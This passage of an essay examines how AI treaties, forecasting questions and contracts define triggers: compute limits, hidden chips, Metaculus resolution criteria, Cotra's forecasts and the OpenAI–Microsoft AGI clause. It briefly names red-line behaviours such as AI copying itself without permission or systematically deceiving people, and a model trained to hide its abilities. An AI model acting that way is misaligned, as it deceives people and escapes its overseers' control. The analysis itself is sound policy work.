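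The institute therefore chose a limit a little below the best open models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A run at the limit would cost about a million dollars. The institute wanted a margin because it expected a year or two to pass before any agreement took effect, while algorithms improved about threefold a year. At that rate, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about 15 months, so the margin would be gone before the two years were up unless governments lowered the limit first.

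The reasons for the lower limits are more practical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so hobbyists are unlikely to need approval by accident. The same chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴.

#### A conversion time for chips

The two-year figure works like the IAEA's conversion time, but it applies only to the largest group of chips that may go unmonitored. A state that hid more chips than that would need much less time. Scher and colleagues also give rough judgements of how easily authorities could find data centres of different sizes.

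| Hidden chips (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Could authorities find them? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easily |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a banned run between two monthly inspections. Besides inspections, the draft relies on sources such as intelligence agencies, records of chip sales and whistleblowers. It also provides for continuous monitoring of declared chips, which makes sense because 100,000 of them could cross the limit in an afternoon.

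A low limit also gives other states more time to find hidden chips before they can train a dangerous model. If models became dangerous only at 10²⁶ operations, the same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to train one. If danger began just above 10²⁴, they would need less than two weeks.

A developer can easily predict when a run will meet this trigger, and so can rival governments if the run takes place in a declared facility. Proving that a secret run took place would be much harder than proving a nuclear test, because other countries can record the seismic waves from an underground explosion. The evidence left by a training run is a model file, logs and electricity records, all of which the suspected state controls.

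Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton cap as a precedent and argue that numerical limits prevent disputes about the meaning of words. The cap's history supports only part of this argument. Hardly anyone disputed what 150 kilotons meant, but the two sides argued for more than a decade about whether particular tests had exceeded it.

### Other compute limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which specify limits. The four are MIRI's draft, the "pause button" proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a plan by Anthony Aguirre and a plan by Andrea Miotti. The last column below shows how long the largest unregulated cluster would take to reach the banned level if its chips ran at full speed.

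| Proposal | Regulated above | Banned above | Largest unregulated cluster | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s | 2 years |
| Pause button | Not specified | 10²⁵ | Not specified | – |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁸ operations a second (about 1,000 H100s) | 32 years |
| Miotti | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁷ operations a second (about 100 H100s) | 317 years |

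The bans differ by a factor of 1,000, which is more than six years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. The regulated levels vary even more. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drafted by Miotti and Akash Wasil, sets a threshold of 10²¹, a ten-thousandth of the level in Miotti's plan above. A state that disliked one of these numbers could cite the others against it. The leaders who chose 150 kilotons also had no scientific reason for the exact figure, but they did not have to guess where a catastrophe would begin.

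Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would also limit how fast anyone may run a model, to 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed. It would count the computation used to train a larger model towards the training total of any smaller model that learns from its output, so a developer could not use distillation to get under the training limit.

The pause-button paper gives 10²⁵ operations as an example of a ceiling but does not make clear what happens when a training run crosses it. The paper aims to prevent training runs above a critical level, and *How to Catch a GPU* accordingly lists the figure as a prohibition. In the passage that gives the figure, however, crossing it leads only to "higher scrutiny", and a state that had crossed it would surely prefer that reading.

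The paper proposes that experts lower the ceiling when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than its predecessors needed. That keeps the limit up to date, but only after somebody has built the more efficient model, perhaps legally. The paper also suggests chips with tamper-proof caps that would make a forbidden run impossible. If the caps worked, states would have less to argue about, because no one would have to prove a breach afterwards.

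### The conditional AI safety treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes using a compute threshold only to decide which models need oversight. Auditors would examine each model above the threshold, as well as its developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could then pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

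A developer could predict the audit long before training but could not confidently predict a pause. "Unacceptable" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and auditors would have to apply it using tests that, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, cannot certify a model as safe. The treaty does at least name who decides, which matters more when the wording is vague, because each government could otherwise announce its own finding.

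A network of national institutes might not agree. Suppose the American and British institutes consider a Chinese model too dangerous and the Chinese institute disagrees. Letting training continue until they resolve the dispute would give China a reason to prolong it, but stopping training in the meantime would give China's rivals a reason to start disputes. The treaty would have to specify whether training continues during a dispute and how many institutes it takes to order a pause.

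Some proposals use no numbers. In one that Scholefield and colleagues review, a joint international laboratory would develop any model above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop one above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures existed. Governments might agree on those words more easily than on a number, but only because each could interpret them differently.

### Red lines and bans on an outcome

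In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues cite this call as a motive for their draft. Such a ban needs to define both what it forbids and when it ends. The second definition would be as easy to dispute as the first, since a government eager to resume development could point to a favourable survey of scientists.

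Calls for red lines are usually more specific, listing things that no AI system should be able to do, such as copying itself without permission, acquiring resources on a large scale or systematically deceiving people. These abilities are more directly related to the danger than compute is, but they are harder to predict before training. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for autonomous replication also showed how differently people can interpret such a line before any model reaches it.

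#### The legal objection

Some proposals would ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as any AI that might lead to human extinction. To a lawyer, this definition is obviously flawed because a law has to apply before the harm occurs. If only extinction could prove that the ban covered a system, the ban could not be enforced, because no court would remain.

Defenders of broad definitions point out that courts routinely use vague terms, and that a jury can tell murder from manslaughter without a numerical threshold. But a jury's mistake doesn't threaten society, as a mistake about AGI might. Companies are also good at finding ways around unclear laws, as they do with taxes, and a ban on AGI would achieve little if developers could mostly avoid it.

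Other fields of law deal with this by penalising an earlier step. European data protection law allows regulators to fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data. American export law forbids supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever the exporter intended. The IAEA watches for missing plutonium instead of waiting for evidence of a bomb. On this view, a ban on AGI should prohibit the steps that make a catastrophe possible.

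The objection is right about evidence but slightly overstated, because a definition can refer to what a system could do. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A model could meet that definition before anybody dies, but in practice nobody could prove it in time, as with the minister's draft discussed at the beginning.

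Scher and colleagues avoid this problem with a presumption. If a developer exceeds the draft's limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that it aims to create superintelligence. An accuser then has to prove only the amount of compute or the number of chips, not what the model can do or what its makers wanted.

#### Whether precise limits invite gaming

The usual objection to precise limits is that developers will game them. The nuclear test ban partly supports this, since weapons laboratories did much of what they wanted while staying below 150 kilotons. Compute limits are easier to game, because improving algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues also worry that a ban aimed only at machine learning would encourage researchers to invent other methods.

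The draft treaty therefore adds more restrictions. Training runs above 10²² operations may use only techniques on an approved list, and a separate article restricts research that would make AI more capable. The draft also contains a general promise not to "materially advance toward ASI", or artificial superintelligence. These provisions close some gaps, but they are much harder to verify than a count of operations. A new algorithm may fit in a notebook, and a government that suspects secret research would have to rely on interviews and informants.

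The risk that developers will game the limits is a good reason to combine several and revise them often, but not to define the ban by its outcome instead. A ban on AI that could cause extinction would be even easier to evade, because a developer would only have to insist that its own model could not cause it. Getting around a compute limit requires hiding chips or finding a more efficient method.

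There is still disagreement about how much evasion a treaty can tolerate. The superpowers could overlook a test of 160 kilotons because it hardly affected the balance between them. An AI treaty could tolerate small breaches in the same way only if its limit were far below the level of danger, and nobody knows where that level is.

### What a state would gain by disputing

The United States and the Soviet Union both continued to test while they argued about the 150-kiloton limit. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a declared training run can't start until both American and Chinese inspectors approve it, so a government that argues with them only delays its own developers.

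Either country's inspectors can withhold approval, so one country could obstruct its rival's harmless projects by claiming to have doubts about them. The treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the United States and China can each veto these too. The exceptions also require judging a project's purpose, which the test-ban negotiators avoided by basing their ban on location.

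Governments would gain most from disputes when the limits need to change. The head of the technical body can lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China support it. If one of these governments knew that its developers had found a way to train much better models within the old limit, it could restore that limit by withholding its support. If algorithms continued to improve threefold a year despite the restrictions on research, after three years of deadlock a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today.

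An accused state might also gain by denying a secret run, because the accuser's best evidence could come from spies or intercepted messages that it would not want to publish. Inspectors who examine training code and data also learn how a rival builds its models. In 1990 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence similarly worried that Soviet inspectors would collect secrets at the Nevada test site. A government could therefore have reasons other than guilt to resist an inspection, so its refusal is weaker evidence that it broke the treaty.

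Before signing a treaty, two governments could reduce one source of dispute by repeating the experiment of 1988. Each would carry out a training run whose size was known only to itself and a neutral referee, and the other would estimate that size from power use, network traffic and whatever else the treaty would let it observe. Both would then know how large their errors were before either had reason to accuse the other. The exercise would show them how far to trust an estimate for chips they had found, but it would not help them find hidden ones.

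## Resolution criteria in AI forecasting

Forecasting websites can accept questions that nobody can answer confidently beforehand, because a forecaster only has to give a probability. They try to avoid questions whose answers people will still dispute afterwards, because the answers determine the forecasters' scores. States that sign a treaty, by contrast, need a trigger they can foresee, because they will have to act on it.

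The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.81. Two people who expect the same future may give these two forecasts because they read the question differently, and one will then score better only because their reading happened to match the one used to resolve the question.

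Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract. Readers should be able to agree, before and after the event, whether an outcome meets the criteria. The site gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and prefers one about the country's 2050 score in a named report on political freedom.

Even one person's forecast can depend heavily on the criteria. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, which runs a forecasting contest, put the chance of an AI-created hit song at anywhere from 5% to 80%, depending on, for example, whether a song would count if people wrote it and an AI only sang it. Someone with the same estimates who thought the two extreme readings equally likely would do best to answer 42.5%, which would be a poor forecast under either reading.

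### The clairvoyant test

The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed checking a question before anyone forecasts on it. The test is whether an imaginary clairvoyant, who can see every future newspaper and instrument reading but has no judgement of her own, could answer the question without asking what it means. "Will AI transform the economy by 2030?" fails because she would have to ask what counts as transforming it. "Will the official estimate of US economic growth in 2030 exceed 5%?" comes much closer, though she might still ask which estimate.

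Questions about what an AI system is able to do are harder to resolve than they look, because there will be no result to report if nobody runs the test. In January 2026, METR researcher Cotra defined nearly full automation of AI research on the blog Planned Obsolescence as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%. The threshold is precise, but no company is likely to fire its researchers to test it.

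A question can also pass the clairvoyant test and still be of little use. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance, which correspond roughly to clarity and fit. Tetlock is a psychologist who co-led the team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. Policymakers wanted to know whether the eurozone was stable, but the tournament could only include questions about things like Spanish bond yields, each of which reveals little about the eurozone's stability.

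Forecasters may also answer the larger question by mistake. One question in the tournament was whether Swiss or French medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. According to Tetlock, some people with strong views read it as asking whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. The teams did find polonium, but it could have got there in several ways.

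### The "weakly general" AI question

In January 2020 Metaculus opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), on which about 1,800 people have now forecast. It avoids defining intelligence and instead lists things that a system must do:

- It must reliably pass a Turing test "of the type" needed for a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.
- It must score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
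- It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It may see only images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.
- A single unified system must do all of this.

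#### A Turing test without a contest

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a regular contest of this kind. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 final, in which four judges each questioned four chatbots, paired with four people, for 25 minutes at a time. A chatbot needed to fool half the judges to win the silver medal. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest, so this criterion is no longer being tested.

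The old rules would have been a poor measure of passing "reliably" anyway, because even a perfect imitation would miss the silver medal about three times in ten. If judges cannot distinguish a chatbot from a person, each has an even chance of guessing wrong, and the chance that at least two of the four do so is 1 − (1 + 4)/16, or 69%.

Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on the prize itself, so it became unanswerable when the contest ended, and the site resolved it as ambiguous in March 2025. The weakly general AI question can still be resolved because its wording, "of the type", allows an equivalent test. The moderators have explained how they interpret that phrase, based partly on old transcripts in which judges put Winograd schemas to the chatbots. But someone still has to hold a suitable test, and the moderators have to accept it.

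Most published results so far come from easier tests. Traders on *AGI When*, a play-money market on Manifold, discussed an experiment in which participants mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. At that rate, it would fool at least two of four judges about 94% of the time. But the conversations lasted only five minutes, and an expert with 25 minutes can look for a weakness and keep testing it.

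A judge could identify a model by asking for something that commercial models refuse to provide. Showing too much knowledge can also expose a model, for instance if it gives the exact population of Norway when most people would say they had no idea. For a model to pass the test, its developer would have to train it to hide its abilities and pretend to be human, which few customers want. If no model has passed, that is therefore weak evidence that models lack general ability.

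#### The other criteria

A typical Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader must work out what "it" means. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5%, just short of the required 90%, on Winogrande, a large collection of such puzzles given as an example in the question. Anyone can still run the test, but the puzzles have been public since 2019, so newer models may have seen them in training. The criteria require a "robust" version but don't define the word.

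Models had passed the required level of mathematics by 2023, when GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT math section and the criterion required about 600. In July 2026, several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The obstacle is the criterion's limit on training data. Developers train models on much of the public internet, which contains many old exams, and they rarely disclose exactly what data they use. Read literally, the criterion excludes a model trained on ten SAT papers even if it can solve the hardest Olympiad problem.

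Anyone can still test a model on Montezuma's Revenge. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is about 22 million frames. Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours in June 2026, which suggests that general models can learn long games. But Pokémon gives the player unlimited time to choose a move, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. It is also unclear whether a model trained on guides to the game has "learned" it from the screen.

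The requirement for a unified system is meant to exclude a collection of programs that were each built for one test. The system should be able to explain its answer to an exam problem, for example, or describe what it sees in the game. This distinction was easier to apply in 2020 than it is now that language models routinely use other software. A moderator might have to decide whether a chatbot that writes and runs a game-playing program is one system or two. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of this requirement and Montezuma's Revenge.

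#### A date that hardly moved

In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027. Forecasters put a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026 and another quarter after 1 November 2029. In late October 2025 the median had been 17 October 2027, six weeks later than the July 2026 median. When the Manifold market opened, the median had been 18 October 2025, which passed without a resolution.

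AI advanced quickly between October 2025 and July 2026, so the median is a poor gauge of progress. One explanation is that much of what remains depends on gathering evidence, since somebody has to hold the Turing test, run the game and establish what was in the training data. Forecasters may also doubt that a model can fool an expert for 25 minutes. A reader can't separate these two reasons using the median alone.

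### The stricter question

Metaculus has a harder question about the first "general" AI system, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the question's criteria. They include a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text. The system must also answer exam questions across many fields, solve programming problems and assemble a scale-model car from written instructions. Because the question specifies its own Turing test, its resolution does not depend on one contest, but somebody still has to organise the test.

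The median for this question moved much further, from June 2033 in late October 2025 to 8 November 2030 in July 2026. In October 2025, the forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029. If the two groups of forecasters held similar views, they expected a requirement other than conversation, perhaps the model car, to delay the resolution of the stricter question.

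Adding difficult tasks to the criteria doesn't necessarily improve their fit. A system that could do all office work but not control a robot would transform the economy without meeting them. The criteria may also be too weak. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the stricter question would resolve on a system that the market's creator did not consider real AGI. But very few people had traded in that market, and its creator will resolve it by personal judgment, so the figure shows little more than that some people share the worry.

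Other forecasts depend on the same kind of definition. Metaculus hosts questions about the world "five years after AGI", including one on what share of Americans will have jobs. The median answer from 28 forecasters was 39.7%. That share may differ greatly between five years after a chatbot passes a few tests and five years after machines can do most jobs, so the answer depends on which event a moderator uses to start the five years.

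### Ten forecasts, scored early

In January 2026 Cotra also forecast what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. For each of five fields, she described a task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. She published her provisional verdicts in Planned Obsolescence (2026) in August.

| Field | Task at 80% | Verdict in August | Task at 20% | Verdict in August |
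|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Clearly not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not yet, but close | Make a longer film that could pass as a festival entry | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make a ten-hour game as good as a named favourite | Clearly not met |
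| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Decisively met | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Ambiguous, "beaten in spirit" |

The Olympiad forecast was the easiest to settle because the problem, the date and the marking scheme were all set independently of Cotra. The Pokémon verdict took more argument because she had no measured time for a typical ten-year-old. She judged that Fable's 50 hours were not far off what a child would need. She also compared the computation a model uses with estimates for a child's brain, which made the model look even more efficient.

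The forecast about the mathematics paper was harder to judge. By August, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, and Cotra at first thought her forecast had clearly been beaten. Several people then told her that AI could not explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself. She called the forecast "beaten in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she wrote it, though a strict reader would point out that she had written "write a paper".

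The other main source of doubt was a lack of documented cases, as with the birthday party. Existing AI agents seemed able to invite guests, track replies and order a cake, but nobody had documented an agent organising a whole party. Cotra used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help with the scoring. Fable's answer was that an agent had probably done it without anyone publishing the result, while Sol's was that this had probably not happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but left the verdict as unclear.

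Cost also made the forecasts harder to resolve. Where a forecast was ambiguous, she had allowed the AI a budget similar to what a person would charge for the task. If an agent could plan the party only with more preparation and computing than a parent would pay for, the capability would exist but the forecast might still be false. She had planned to let friends who know the field well decide cases that were too expensive to test.

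In January, the harder gaming task was to match "a top player", with some time to learn. The August post describes it as matching a top player who has been playing for 50 hours, which is probably easier. This slight change in wording didn't affect the verdict, because AI agents were still well below that level.

These rulings affect how good a forecaster Cotra appears to be. If the year had ended in August and she had counted the party, the visual novel and the mathematics paper as met, four of the five 80% forecasts and one of the five 20% forecasts would have come true, which is exactly what those probabilities imply. Her average Brier score would have been 0.16. If she had counted none of the three, only two of the 80% forecasts and none of the 20% forecasts would have come true. Her score would then have been 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50%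 every time.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but was wary of drawing larger conclusions. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she noted that this also makes them disproportionately easy for AI. A developer can more easily train a model repeatedly on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as Olympiad-style mathematics, than on running a wedding, where success depends on caterers, relatives and changes of plan. Clear questions may therefore tend to resolve before AI has the broader ability they are meant to represent.

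### How much a yes reveals

The price of clarity can be calculated. Suppose people really want to know whether AI will be able to do most office work by some date, and the chance of that is 40%. They forecast on a question with clear criteria instead. If AI can do most office work, the question resolves yes 70% of the time. If it can't, the question still resolves yes 20% of the time. Over 100 possible futures, the average result would be:

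| | Question resolves yes | Question resolves no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most office work | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| It cannot | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The probability that the question resolves yes is (0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 40%, the same as the probability that AI can do office work. A perfect forecast on the question would therefore look like a perfect forecast of AI doing office work. But if the question resolves yes, there is still a 30% chance (12/40) that AI can't do the work, and if it resolves no, there is a 20% chance (12/60) that it can.

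The two probabilities match here because the 12 missed cases balance the 12 false yeses. If the tasks are easier for AI than the office work they represent, false yeses become more common. If their rate were 35% instead of 20%, the question would have a 49% chance of resolving yes, and a yes would leave a 43% chance that the real thing had not happened. Forecasters could still earn excellent scores, because their scores depend only on how the question resolves.

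### Clusters of narrow questions

Tetlock's remedy is to ask several clear questions that each capture part of the larger one. To judge whether China was becoming more aggressive, for example, a tournament could ask about naval clashes, fishing disputes, drone sales and defence spending. Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights* describes how the forecasting company Good Judgment does this for businesses. The company replaces a vague question about market conditions with narrower ones, such as what the average US tariff on Chinese imports will be on a given day.

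The odds that the real thing has happened start at 40 to 60. Under the error rates in the last example, a yes multiplies these odds by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and a no by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. If the errors on three such questions are independent, three yeses raise the probability to 97%. Two yeses and a no give 75%, only slightly more than the 70% from a single yes.

Independent indicators are hard to find. Questions about three coding benchmarks may all resolve yes because of one improvement in training, and together they might then reveal little more than any one of them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore recommend indicators that correlate strongly with the outcome and weakly with one another. An indicator also needs a reasonable chance of happening. A nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly increase the estimated risk of human extinction, but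 it is so unlikely that forecasters would almost never learn anything from a question about it.

Karger and colleagues also propose a way to compare questions before they resolve. Forecasters estimate the probability of a later outcome X twice, once on the assumption that an early event A happens and once on the assumption that it doesn't. The evidence ratio is

E = |mean P(X if A) − mean P(X if not A)| / (ε + average spread of the forecasts),

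where the spread is the standard deviation of the forecasters' answers and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In their illustration, the chance of world economic growth above 15% by 2045 is 45% if an AI system scores more than 70% on a programming benchmark by 2030, and 10% if none does. If the answers in each case have a standard deviation of 10 points, E is about 3.5. Whether the Boston Red Sox win a baseball championship makes no difference to the growth forecast, so E is zero.

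A series of such questions forms a conditional tree. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea by asking experts to build trees for the debate over AI risk. The evidence ratio measures only what forecasters believe would change their minds, and they can be wrong about which events lead to which outcomes.

The AI Digest survey for 2025 is an example of a cluster of questions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, about half of the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research and the rest concerned effects in the wider world. Cotra overestimated most of the benchmark scores but underestimated revenue. She predicted that three AI companies' combined annualized revenue would reach $17 billion, while the survey's figure was $30.5 billion. A single question on either subject would have given a misleading impression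 of her outlook.

Even a question about revenue can be unclear. The survey gave a starting figure of about $4.5 billion, which implied almost sevenfold growth. A friend of Cotra's put the starting figure at about $6.4 billion, which would make the growth less than fivefold. Cotra had probably made her forecast by multiplying the survey's figure, so an error in that figure would have carried through to her forecast.

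Even with a cluster of questions, somebody has to decide what a mixed result means. If AI passes the coding benchmarks but has little effect on employment, optimists and sceptics can each emphasise the result that suits them. Tetlock suggests having the two sides choose questions in advance and state how far each answer would change their minds. That would help, but he doubts that famous commentators would take part, since their followers already expect them to win.

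### Letting somebody decide

Another option is to let a person judge the result. Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolves yes if either Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. Both are AI safety researchers, and they disagreed about the pace of progress. Either could recognise a genuine success that the written terms did not anticipate. Traders still argued over the terms, and the site changed "by 2025" in the title to "by the end of 2025" to clarify the deadline.

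Letting a judge use discretion helps a question resolve as intended only if forecasters trust the judge. *Forecasters What Do They Know* warns that broad questions deter people who don't want to predict somebody's whims, while narrow ones can miss what matters or encourage people to game the measure. In the Manifold market on weak AGI, one trader refused to bet because the result depended on agreement among industry experts, whom the trader considered biased.

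Tetlock describes a version in which forecasters predict what a panel of experts will conclude, for example about whether Russia has become more aggressive over the year. A panel can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the question, and forecasters can often guess its verdict. But they are then predicting the panel's opinion, so a forecaster who is right about Russia can lose points if the experts are wrong.

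The Metaculus guide *Question Writing* forbids question writers from giving themselves or other users the power to resolve a question. It also rules out questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough. For questions that might rank in the top 1% by impact, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to choose the answer that best matches the criteria.

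When the criteria fail, the site can withdraw a question without scoring it. Since April 2023 it has done this in two ways. A question resolves as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened. Staff annul it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't say how to treat them or rests on an assumption that turned out to be false. A question about Cotra's birthday party would probably resolve as ambiguous. One about her mathematics paper would be closer to an annulment, because most of the doubt is about what the words cover.

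Resolution criteria can fail even when the capability seems as concrete as ordering coffee. On 10 January 2025, Metaculus opened *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025), about whether people could do so through a major AI interface before 2026. About 1,300 people forecast on it and put the chance at 75%, but Metaculus annulled it on 30 January. Writing on Astral Codex Ten a year later, a disappointed contestant called it a favourite question of 2025 and concluded that the hardest part of forecasting is asking the right question, with all the necessary exceptions.

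Annulling a question protects forecasters from losing points because of flawed criteria they didn't write, but it also discards the information the question might have provided. Staff can sometimes clarify the criteria while a question is open, though this may hurt people who forecast on a different reading. The risk that criteria will fail grows with time. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a question that depends on a news outlet that later closes. Metaculus normally tries to find an equivalent source in such cases, but, as with the Loebner Prize, there may not be one.

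Strict rulings also have drawbacks. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* notes that Metaculus questions sometimes resolve against the fairly obvious answer because of what most people consider a technicality. The same commenter thinks many people would not bother asking questions if every site required that much precision.

### Borrowing a question as a policy trigger

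Criteria that work for a forecasting contest can fail when money or legal duties depend on them. A legislator who needs a definition of advanced AI might borrow one of these questions, so that certain duties apply once Metaculus resolves it. The appeal is that the criteria already exist and well over a thousand people have had reason to look for flaws in them. Some commercial contracts also attach consequences to a definition of AGI.

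Developers have a great deal of power over the result, while forecasters usually have little. Without making its model less capable, a company that wanted to avoid the duties a trigger imposes could decline to enter the model in a Turing test, train it to admit that it is an AI, or keep its training data secret so that nobody could count the SAT exams in it. A company could also cooperate with the tests when a declaration of AGI would help it attract investors.

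For questions about when something will happen, Metaculus uses the date the criteria were met, even if the evidence becomes conclusive only later. That is fair to forecasters, but in a law it could mean that a developer's duties had begun months before anyone could have known about them. If a question were annulled, the law would have no ruling and would need a default.

A forecasting question also gives little warning when it resolves, because it normally resolves only after the event. Anthropic, by contrast, could declare its threshold for AI-accelerated research met based on what it expected. The running forecast is available earlier and is more usable than the resolution. In July 2026, forecasters gave at least a 25% chance that the criteria for the weakly general AI question would be met within the following nine months, well above the 5% at which a developer in the earlier example should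 start securing its servers.

Using the forecast itself as the trigger would create other weaknesses. People can submit forecasts on Metaculus without risking money, so a company with a stake in the outcome could ask its employees to submit late dates. The forecast also depends on things like whether anyone will organise a Turing test, which have little to do with danger.

Even an honest and timely resolution may not settle what a government should do. Suppose that, in the office-work example, reaching the real capability would lead to a $1 billion loss without precautions. By the earlier arithmetic, a $50 million precaution is worthwhile if the chance that the capability has been reached is above 5%, and a $300 million pause is worthwhile if it is above 30%. That chance is 70% after a yes and 20% after a no, so the government should require the precaution without waiting for the question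 to resolve. The answer does affect the decision to pause, which is worthwhile after a yes but not after a no. If the government followed the answer, 12 out of every 100 possible futures would have an unnecessary pause, and another 12 would have no pause when one was needed.

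## Who decides, and how early and late tests are combined

A badly worded question on Metaculus still gets a result, because everyone who forecasts there has accepted that the site's staff will rule on it. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was clearly worded, but neither superpower accepted anyone else's ruling on whether a test had exceeded it.

A trusted decider can make up for vague wording. If six in ten qualified judges would rule that a model meets a definition, two judges picked at random would agree only 52% of the time, but there is still only one answer if the contract names one judge beforehand. This settles the dispute but doesn't make the ruling easier to predict, because both sides face six-to-four odds until the judge decides. A decider can make its rulings more predictable by publishing its reasons or by giving rulings in advance, as some tax authorities do.

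### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the partnership began in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The contract later became public in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

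Two careful readers could easily disagree about that definition. "Most" work might mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. A system that does an accountant's job at a hundredth of the cost, but makes twice as many mistakes, might or might not outperform the accountant. OpenAI's own board, an interested party, could cut off Microsoft's access by deciding that AI had reached that point. A vague definition and an interested decider are easy to accept when nobody expects the trigger to be met. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the arrangement in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

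Under a later agreement, from 2023, OpenAI would reportedly achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older definition, and notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The board was therefore unlikely to be able to declare AGI soon after the agreement.

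The figure made the definition look more precise than it was. Accountants can audit past profits, but judging an "ability to generate" them requires forecasting prices, costs and competition. Profit is also a poor proxy for general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising on an ordinary chatbot, while a system that could do most human work might earn little if rivals sold similar ones cheaply. Profit did suit one purpose of the contract, which was to let investors recover their agreed return before losing their rights.

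#### The expert panel

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed who decides whether AGI has been reached. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any AGI declaration it made. In *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, Nolan (2025) judged that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions. The companies also made less depend on the ruling, and they reduced its consequences further in April 2026.

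| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
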